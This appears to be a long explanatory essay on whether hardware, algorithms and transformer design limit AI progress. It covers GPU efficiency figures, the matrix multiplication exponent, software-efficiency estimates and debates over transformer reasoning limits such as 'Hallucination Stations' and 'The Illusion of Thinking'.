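Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and works for the computing company Together AI, replied the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of the capacity of the hardware they already have. Training runs for leading models often achieve only about 20% of the chips' maximum arithmetic rate, and systems that answer users often achieve less than 10%. He also argued that models lag behind the hardware, because the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced any models.

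Full use of the hardware would make training at most five times faster, and nobody achieves full use. The low figure for answering users is weaker evidence, because it partly follows from Dettmers's premise about moving data. Grouping requests can recover some of that capacity, but software can't make a chip read its memory faster than its maximum rate. Fu's point about lagging models is stronger. Replacing H100s with the same number of Rubin chips multiplies the maximum 8-bit arithmetic rate by almost nine, but roughly triples the power.

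Chip specifications can be used to test Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second.

| FLOP per joule | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), chip only | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹² | not available |
| B300 (2025), chip only | 1.9 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| B300 with other equipment | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹² | 7.1 × 10¹² |
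| Rubin (2026), whole site | 1.6 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 1.4 to 2 × 10¹³ |

Over the two steps, efficiency at 16 bits rose only about 1.8-fold from the H100 to Rubin, while the earlier trend of doubling every 2.7 years would have given about 2.8-fold in four years. At 8 bits, it rose nearly fourfold, faster than the trend. The Rubin figures may be slightly high, since the site has only 2.5 kilowatts per chip and AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists up to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip alone.

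Dettmers was therefore largely right about 16-bit arithmetic, and right that manufacturers now face trade-offs. The B300 performs 50% more 4-bit operations than its predecessor, the B200, using 17% more power and the same manufacturing process. But its 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, fell from 40 trillion operations a second to 1.39 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Dettmers was wrong that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. From the B300 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic per chip nearly quadrupled, and the speed of memory, which he argues is the bottleneck, rose 2.75-fold. He expected memory to improve, but treated this as a minor exception.

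AI systems also kept improving. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate of increase went from about 12 points a year to about 16, so the plateau Dettmers had suggested might be starting had not appeared. His forecast runs until December 2027, two years after his essay, so it hasn't yet failed.

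We can't tell from the index why AI improved, because better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms all raise the score. A steady rise is consistent with Dettmers's premise that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, since the computing used for the largest training runs had been growing about 4.2-fold a year when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote. The evidence so far therefore counts against his view that those resources were about to run out, but not against the premise itself.

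Fu and Dettmers disagree less about what AI can do than their titles suggest. In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said AI agents could already help with some of the hardest GPU programming, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind.

### What holds developers back in 2026

The shortages developers face are all engineering limits. Rubin carries 3.6 times as much stacked memory as the H100, and NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site needs 12 million gigabytes of it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. New factories would relieve the shortage, but they take years to build.

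Electricity for AI is scarce in particular places but not worldwide. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, with chips at 20% of their 8-bit maximum, would need about 370,000 Rubin chips and nearly a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few places can supply that much to one customer without new power stations and transmission lines. Worldwide, Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used only 0.1 to 0.3% of all electricity. It thought this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply by about another 3,000-fold. The minimum energy set by Landauer's limit is only about a ten-millionth of what the Rubin chips use at 8 bits.

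The price of electricity matters less than its availability. Renting a B300 costs $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, depending on the supplier, according to SemiAnalysis. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its 1.9 kilowatts of power cost 19 cents an hour, so most of the rent pays for the hardware and the supplier's other costs, which can fall as manufacturing improves.

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP on B300s would cost about $8 billion at the same 20% utilisation and $2.52 an hour, the middle of SemiAnalysis's three prices. If training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year and the price of computing stayed the same, a run two years later would cost nearly $140 billion. Scaling could therefore slow within a few years, much as Dettmers expects, because nobody will pay for the next, larger run, even if the chips are still millions of times less efficient than physics allows.

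## How much more can better software get from the same hardware?

Programmers can speed up a program by making the same algorithm use the hardware more efficiently or by switching to an algorithm that needs fewer steps. The chip's maximum rate limits the gains from the first approach. A new algorithm can save far more, but for most problems nobody has proved the fewest steps an algorithm could take.

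### Running the same algorithm better

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that once transistors stop shrinking, computers will have to get faster through better software, algorithms and chip designs. In their best-known example, they multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices about 60,000 times faster than a plain Python program did. Schardl (2023), one of Leiserson's co-authors, gives the steps of a similar exercise from an MIT course, with a total speedup of about 53,000 times.

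| Version | Seconds | Times faster than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 |
| All 18 processor cores | 3.0 | 18 |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

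Every version does the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Python is slow because it works out what each instruction means every time it runs it, while a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops helps because the computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches eight neighbouring numbers at a time. The original program reads down a column, so it uses only one of the eight. Splitting the matrices into blocks that fit in fast memory reduces the memory traffic that Hong and Kung's theorem is about. Vector instructions help because each one handles several numbers at once.

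The last version runs at 42% of the machine's maximum rate, so even a perfect program using the same method on the same machine could be only about 2.4 times faster.

Most programmers get much of this gain without effort. In PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), one call to NumPy, a library of ready-made routines, was about 3,000 times faster than plain Python. AI developers already use such libraries, so they have much less left to gain. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve made one important routine for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

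### Finding a better algorithm

Suppose an investor has a list of a share's daily gains and losses and wants to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total. Adding up every run separately takes on the order of n³ steps for n days. A better method goes through the list once. For each day, it finds the best run ending that day, which is either that day alone or that day added to the best run ending the day before. With changes of 3, −5, 4, −1 and 2, the best totals ending on each day are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 5, so the answer is 5, the largest of these.

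For a million days of data, going from n³ to n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of a trillion. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with a roughly 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years. No program can improve the growth rate further, because it has to look at every number in case it is large enough to change the answer.

To find out how typical such gains are, Sherry and Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, and measured how far the worst-case running time had fallen for each problem. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer.

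For problems of size one million, the median algorithm family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware did. At size one billion, the median was 28%, and 43% of families improved faster than hardware. No single rate describes progress in algorithms, because reducing how quickly the work grows with problem size saves more on larger problems. About 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one.

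Just under half the families improved little or not at all. Some had already reached a proved lower bound. In comparison sorting, for example, merge sort's growth rate already matches the minimum. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that some families attracted little attention and that others remain too slow for large instances despite attempts to speed them up. We therefore can't infer from the share of stalled families how many have reached a mathematical limit.

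### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Matrix multiplication has had a longer history of improvement. Let the first matrix have rows a, b and c, d, and let the second have rows e, f and g, h. The top-right entry of the answer is af + bh, and the standard method needs eight products for the four entries. In 1969 Strassen found a way to use seven:

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
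- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top-right entry is p₃ + p₅, because the two terms containing ah cancel. The top-left entry is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, which reuses p₅. The bottom entries, from left to right, are p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and the same trick works inside each block. Doubling n multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as about n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives about 282 million products, compared with 1.07 billion for the standard method.

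Every method needs at least about n² steps, because the answer has n² entries. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to. The table shows how the best proven value fell. Its dates and figures come mostly from the history in Li (2026), *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*. The last column ignores constant factors.

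| Result | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Strassen, 1987 | 2.479 | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Google DeepMind and university researchers, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Size of the answer | 2 | 10¹² |

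For a million rows, progress from 1990 to August 2026 reduced the figure by about 6%. OpenAI's result then reduced it more than fivefold. It overcame an obstacle that Strassen had met in 1987, when he packed many small matrix products into one computation that needed unusually few operations. The small products shared some of their outputs, but an index that counted rows in one product counted columns in another, so they couldn't merge into one large product. The new argument uses many copies of the computation to merge the products, with extra work that becomes negligible. Li shows that this argument alone would have lowered Strassen's 1987 exponent to below 2.322.

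OpenAI then reached 2.25 by starting from polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with 100 coefficients each takes 10,000 products by the school method. But the answer has only 199 coefficients, so a program can evaluate both polynomials at 199 points, multiply the two values at each point and fit a polynomial through the results. That takes 199 products, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the same ingredients can go below 2.25.

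OpenAI's November proof makes the stronger claim that no method can do so. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof shows that every arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. A faster method would let circuits check many separate lists for repeated items with less work than a known lower bound allows.

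The Lean version covers only circuits that don't divide. This gap is probably minor, because Strassen proved in 1973 that division saves no multiplications in problems of this kind when the entries are real or complex numbers. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed that the exponent is 2. Sun's claim and OpenAI's can't both be right. The Lean check supports OpenAI's, but Xataka notes that OpenAI had to withdraw three other papers in October because of a sign error.

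### Why nobody uses the fastest methods

Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program for the Coppersmith–Winograd method of multiplying matrices or for its successors. These methods are impractical because the constant factors that the exponent leaves out are enormous. They get their low exponents by treating huge numbers of small products together, so they are faster than simpler methods only on huge matrices.

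Suppose a method takes a million times n^2.25 steps, an invented figure. The standard method takes about 2n³, so the new one would be faster only for matrices with more than about 40 million rows and columns. At one byte per entry, each matrix would fill 1,600 terabytes. OpenAI's October proof doesn't provide a program. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the proof as non-constructive and quotes the proof's own statement that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given a constructive proof, but that doesn't make the method practical.

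Strassen's method is practical for some large matrices, but its advantage is modest. It replaces one block multiplication with more than a dozen extra block additions, which increases memory traffic, and its rounding errors are larger. AI chips also have circuits built for the standard method. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports speeds 8 to 30 times NumPy's for large matrices of whole numbers, but no such gain for decimal numbers. Each level of Strassen's method removes only an eighth of the remaining multiplications, so an eightfold saving would take 16 levels. Most of the speedup must therefore come from using the hardware better, in a case where NumPy's own routine is poor.

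### What AlphaEvolve found

Strassen's trick, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 in 1970, although some news reports called AlphaEvolve's result the first improvement since 1969. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, Waksman's can't be applied again to blocks of a larger matrix, because it relies on xy being equal to yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices.

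Repeating the 48-product method gives an exponent of about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method and less than 2.38 for other existing methods. The 48-product method is a better starting point at small sizes, though applying it once saves only 2% of the multiplications. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues found a 48-product version that doesn't need complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve also contributed to the August 2026 record. The search for a lower exponent had become a huge numerical optimisation problem. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to refine the program that solved it, which lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They refined a known approach, whereas OpenAI's model introduced a new one two months later.

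### How fast are language-model algorithms improving?

Researchers usually measure software gains in language models by how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same performance. *Effective compute* is the computing power multiplied by this gain, so a model trained with algorithms that need a third as much computing counts as having three times the computing. Published estimates of the gain range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

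The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and other researchers, mostly at Epoch AI. They compared how well the models predicted the next word of standard texts, and found that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of 5.3-fold a year at the fast end and 1.8-fold at the slow end.

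Epoch AI researchers estimated a roughly sixfold gain in 2025, using a scale that combines many tests of what models can do. These tests also reflect training after the main run, such as practice at answering questions and solving problems, which may improve a model's answers without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold measures how much less computing a later model needs to match a score that an earlier, larger model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, and the estimate leaves out the computing used to train the stronger model. They can also choose training data that resembles the tests. This higher estimate therefore describes how quickly the computing needed for an existing ability falls. The most capable models may not gain as much from better algorithms.

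In 2025, Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the improvements they could test or find evidence for on small models added up to less than a hundredfold gain over 11 years. Most of the larger gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. As in Sherry and Thompson's survey, the measured rate of progress depends on the size of the job.

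### Could software add 12 orders of magnitude?

Forethought estimated in its rough research note of 2025 that software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching "effective physical limits". It argues as follows:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. If GPT-6 is as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, training it will take about 10²⁹ FLOP.
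3. If each computation by GPT-6 is as useful as one by a brain, its training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's.
4. Brains aren't the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, the quality of what they learn from could be much higher, and evolution probably didn't find the best algorithms. Davidson and Houlden put these gains at another four to ten orders.
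5. The total is nine to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

The first figure agrees with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In a 2020 report, he multiplied the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between its nerve cells) by 0.1 to 1 signals a second and by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

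The number of FLOP needed to imitate a signal is largely a guess, because nobody knows which details of a synapse matter. Carlsmith also used Landauer's limit to get an upper figure. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which is millions of times his central estimate.

Step 2 was a guess about a future model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which almost certainly used far less than 10²⁹ FLOP, because a run of that size would cost about $80 billion at the B300 rental prices in the previous section. If it used 10²⁷, the gap in step 3 would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. Forethought acknowledges that step 3 is an assumption. Step 4 accounts for more than half of the midpoint and has the least evidence behind it.

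If a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP became 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, it would need only 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a brain performs in 100 seconds by Carlsmith's central estimate. At the low end of his range, the brain would take about 28 hours, and at the high end a tenth of a second. No theorem excludes even a tenth of a second, but it is hard to believe that so little computing could replace decades of human learning. The efficiency gains might also appear only in large training runs, as the gains from the transformer did, in which case small runs would not become this powerful.

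Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. The software figure is better understood as a guess about how inefficient current training is. The note's phrase "effective physical limits" is misleading for software because the calculation uses no law of physics.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, improving by 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years. At sixfold a year it would take about 15 years, and at 60-fold about seven. None of these rates has to continue, and progress may slow as the easier ideas run out.

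### Why there is no lower bound for intelligence

With a lower bound, we would know how much software could still improve, but proving one requires an exact definition of the task. Matrix multiplication can be defined in one line, yet nobody claimed a proof that its exponent is above 2 until 57 years after Strassen's method. Intelligence has no exact definition. Developers can choose a set of test questions instead, but a program could pass any fixed set by storing the answers.

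How much computation learning takes also depends on what the program starts with. Copying a trained model onto another computer takes almost no arithmetic, yet the copy can do everything the original can. A lower bound on training would therefore have to specify what the program may contain beforehand. The comparison with people has the same problem, because a child's brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution, which the 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't include.

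Even for exactly defined problems, the proved lower bounds have usually been far below the time the best known methods take. In August 2026, before the proofs of Valiant's conjecture, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that he was especially excited by a lower bound of about n² log log n for the permanent of an n-by-n grid of numbers. For a grid with a million rows, log log n is only about 4, so the bound is close to n², while the best known method takes exponential time.

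A lower bound on one operation used in AI wouldn't establish a limit on AI software either. For example, a matrix multiplication exponent of exactly 2.25 would limit programs that need exact products of arbitrary matrices. A neural network can often work with approximate products, skip entries close to zero, or use a design with fewer multiplications.

Counting gives some minimums. A system that can recall a billion unrelated facts of 40 bits each must store at least 40 billion bits, or five gigabytes, for the same reason that sorting needs enough comparisons to tell all the starting orders apart. But counting sets a minimum only for storage, not for the computing needed to reason well with those facts. The human brain shows that 20 watts is enough for such reasoning, but nobody has proved a useful lower limit.

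## Does a fixed amount of computing per word limit language models?

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each word it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. This limits what it can work out before it writes the first word of an answer. The limit matters much less if the model can write out intermediate steps, run programs or answer a long series of small questions, because each of these adds computing.

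### What a model does for each token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. To produce one token, a transformer goes through these steps:

1. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of d numbers, which represents the token and its position.
2. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates every list with information from the lists of earlier tokens, weighted by how well they match.
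3. A small network then transforms each list separately, and the results go to the next layer.
4. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to choose the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

One run through the layers is a *pass*. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A longer text takes more computation, because attention has more tokens to compare, but a harder question of the same length doesn't. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) measured this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether it was about renewable energy or an algebra problem. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters.

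### What one pass can compute

Theorems had shown that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called *TC⁰*. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input's length and a number of layers that stays fixed however long the input is. A gate may have any number of inputs, and some gates output whether most of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply long numbers or sort a list, because these tasks split into parts that can run in parallel. They probably can't do some tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) later worked out how much intermediate steps add, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

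Suppose five cups in a row hide balls A, B, C, D and E, and somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 2. The order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CEADB, then ECADB, so ball E ends up first. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), experts widely conjecture that tracking five objects through a sequence of swaps of any length is outside TC⁰, although tracking four is inside it. A transformer's single pass is mathematically limited to TC⁰, so if the conjecture is right, no transformer can track five cups through swap sequences of every length in one pass.

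The conjecture also concerns what happens as the series of swaps grows longer. A transformer could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A long enough series needs more rounds than any fixed number of layers allows, but each extra round doubles the number of swaps the model can handle. A model with 100 layers could therefore in principle handle any series that a person would type. If it fails at 50 swaps, that is probably because training didn't find this method.

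Writing the order after every swap makes the job much easier, because each new line depends only on the line before it and one swap. This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. The table gives Merrill and Sabharwal's results for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need no more than about log n bits of memory |
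| About n | Any job that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last row, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the symbol the machine writes, the direction it moves and its new state. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the moves to get the scanner's position, then uses attention to find the last token it wrote for that position. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run polynomially many passes of the transformer in polynomial time, so those passes can't solve anything outside P.

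The imitation needs small changes to the standard transformer and an idealised form of attention, though the upper limits hold without them. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the theory allows inputs of any length, while a real model has a *context window*, a fixed maximum amount of text it can process at once.

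### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka concluded from the limit on one pass that language models, and AI agents built on them, must fail at many ordinary tasks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given a prompt of N tokens, a model performs about N²·d operations, whatever the prompt asks for.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such tasks exist, and they suggest listing every string of a given length, multiplying matrices, and checking that a tour is the shortest.
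3. Nothing can complete a task correctly in fewer operations than it needs, so the model fails. They call its answer a hallucination even if it happens to be right.
4. A second model that checks the answer has the same limit, and checking can be harder than the task itself. So models can't verify such answers either.

The formula in step 1 badly underestimates the work on short prompts. For the Llama model, d is 3,072, so N²·d for 17 tokens is less than 900,000 operations, but Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion. Comparing tokens takes more work than everything else only when the text is longer than about 19,000 tokens. Still, each pass has a limit, which is what the argument depends on.

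The examples in step 2 are a bigger problem for the argument. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. By the formula, one pass then performs more than a trillion operations, while the standard way to multiply the matrices takes two million. Larger matrices widen the gap, because for n × n matrices N²·d grows as n⁴ and the standard method's operation count grows as n³.

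To verify the shortest tour of 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka assume a checker that compares all 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. The Held–Karp method needs only about 400 million steps, far fewer than the 6.4 trillion operations the Llama model performs on a 1,000-token prompt. One pass through the model therefore has plenty of operations for a problem of this size, but it has few steps in sequence, which is the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal studied.

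Step 3 fails for any model that can write more than one token, because each token requires another pass. To list all 1,024 strings of ten bits, a model has to write at least 1,024 tokens, so it makes at least 1,024 passes. With enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P, which includes every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve in n³ steps.

Sikka and Sikka considered *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They wrote that they intuitively didn't believe these models escape the limit, and left a rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each pass is as limited as before, so a single step of the reasoning might need more computing than a pass provides. But a model can divide such a step into smaller ones, just as every computer program consists of simple operations. Their other reason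 is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is true of tasks that take exponential time, but ordinary programs can't finish large instances of those either. For other tasks, the limit on the number of tokens is an engineering limit.

Sikka and Sikka also mention combining language models with other software to reduce the problem, and accept that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". These concessions matter more than the paper suggests. A model that writes and runs a program needs only enough computing to write it, and a 20-line program can run for a trillion steps. An agent can also call a model any number of times and keep its notes in files. The theorem explicitly includes agents, but its proof doesn't limit the number of calls.

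The claim about verification fails for the same reasons. For many problems in NP, checking a proposed answer also takes far less work than finding one by any known method. For example, a model can send a proof to the proof checker Lean instead of judging it in one pass.

The argument does apply to a model that has to answer immediately. In tests for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), even the largest models could carry out only a few steps of a long task when they weren't allowed to write intermediate reasoning. A company that asks a model for a one-word verdict on a complicated contract can expect the same problem.

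### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Sikka and Sikka cited a June 2025 experiment as evidence that reasoning models have the same limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles that they could make gradually harder.

In the *Tower of Hanoi*, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Checker Jumping*, n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change places. In *River Crossing*, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. In *Blocks World*, the player has to rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible.

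The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller related model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The table shows roughly where accuracy fell to near zero.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Accuracy collapsed at |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 pieces of each colour (24 moves) |
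| River Crossing | No simple formula | 3 pairs (11 moves) |

Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both collapsed on hard instances. As problems approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were well below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers.

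Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the experiment. He says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, while 13 exceed the limit at about 82,000. Models sometimes stopped early, writing that the answer would otherwise be too long. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

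He also found that some River Crossing instances had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that, if the boat holds k people, everyone can cross only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. So six pairs can't cross with a boat for three, and the original experiment counted these cases as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi instances with more than 12 disks, and replied that most failures had nothing to do with output limits. With eight disks, the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen conceded that accuracy collapsed well before the output limit, and suggested that models wrongly predict how much they can write, which could explain why an answer breaks off but not why it contains a wrong move.

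Shojaee and colleagues compared Lawsen's test, which asked for a program, to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. That is reasonable to test, but the result doesn't show that the model lacks a method, since it can write one down correctly. The result also doesn't support Sikka and Sikka. Choosing the next Hanoi move takes very little computing, so a limit on computing per token can't explain why a model gets move 40 wrong.

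### Why long answers go wrong

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer a simpler explanation for the collapse. They assume that attention is always slightly inaccurate, and that in a long, repetitive text the small errors tend to add up in the same direction. The typical total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold.

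The two adjustable numbers in their formula for accuracy are a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table shows the results for the Tower of Hanoi, where c is the number of moves and r is set to 0.0001 for illustration. The last column shows the accuracy if every move instead had the same independent chance of failure, about 0.6%.

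| Disks | Moves | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 68% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% | 21% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% | 4% |

Accuracy stays near 100% and then drops steeply as a few more disks are added, much as in Apple's results, although the model hasn't changed. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula usually fitted well, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. It also doesn't explain why models write less reasoning near the collapse.

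Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* put wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier steps, and the model then made more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but the Qwen3 reasoning models didn't.

### A million steps without an error

If long texts cause errors, one remedy is never to give the model a long text. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Most of them worked at Cognizant AI Lab. Their system, called MAKER, works as follows:

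1. Each call to the model asks for one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position.
2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next call.

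Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate measured for short answers. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. If voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, and the correct answer has probability p and only one rival, the correct answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). A lead of two gives the whole task a 35% chance of success, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%. Thirty disks would make the task about 1,000 times longer, but a lead of four would still give 99.9%.

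MAKER, a system built on a language model, completed a large instance of the Tower of Hanoi without errors. It could do this because its number of passes through the model grew with the number of moves. Sikka and Sikka had mentioned the puzzle as a task that inherently takes exponential time. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, which had by far the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models compared.

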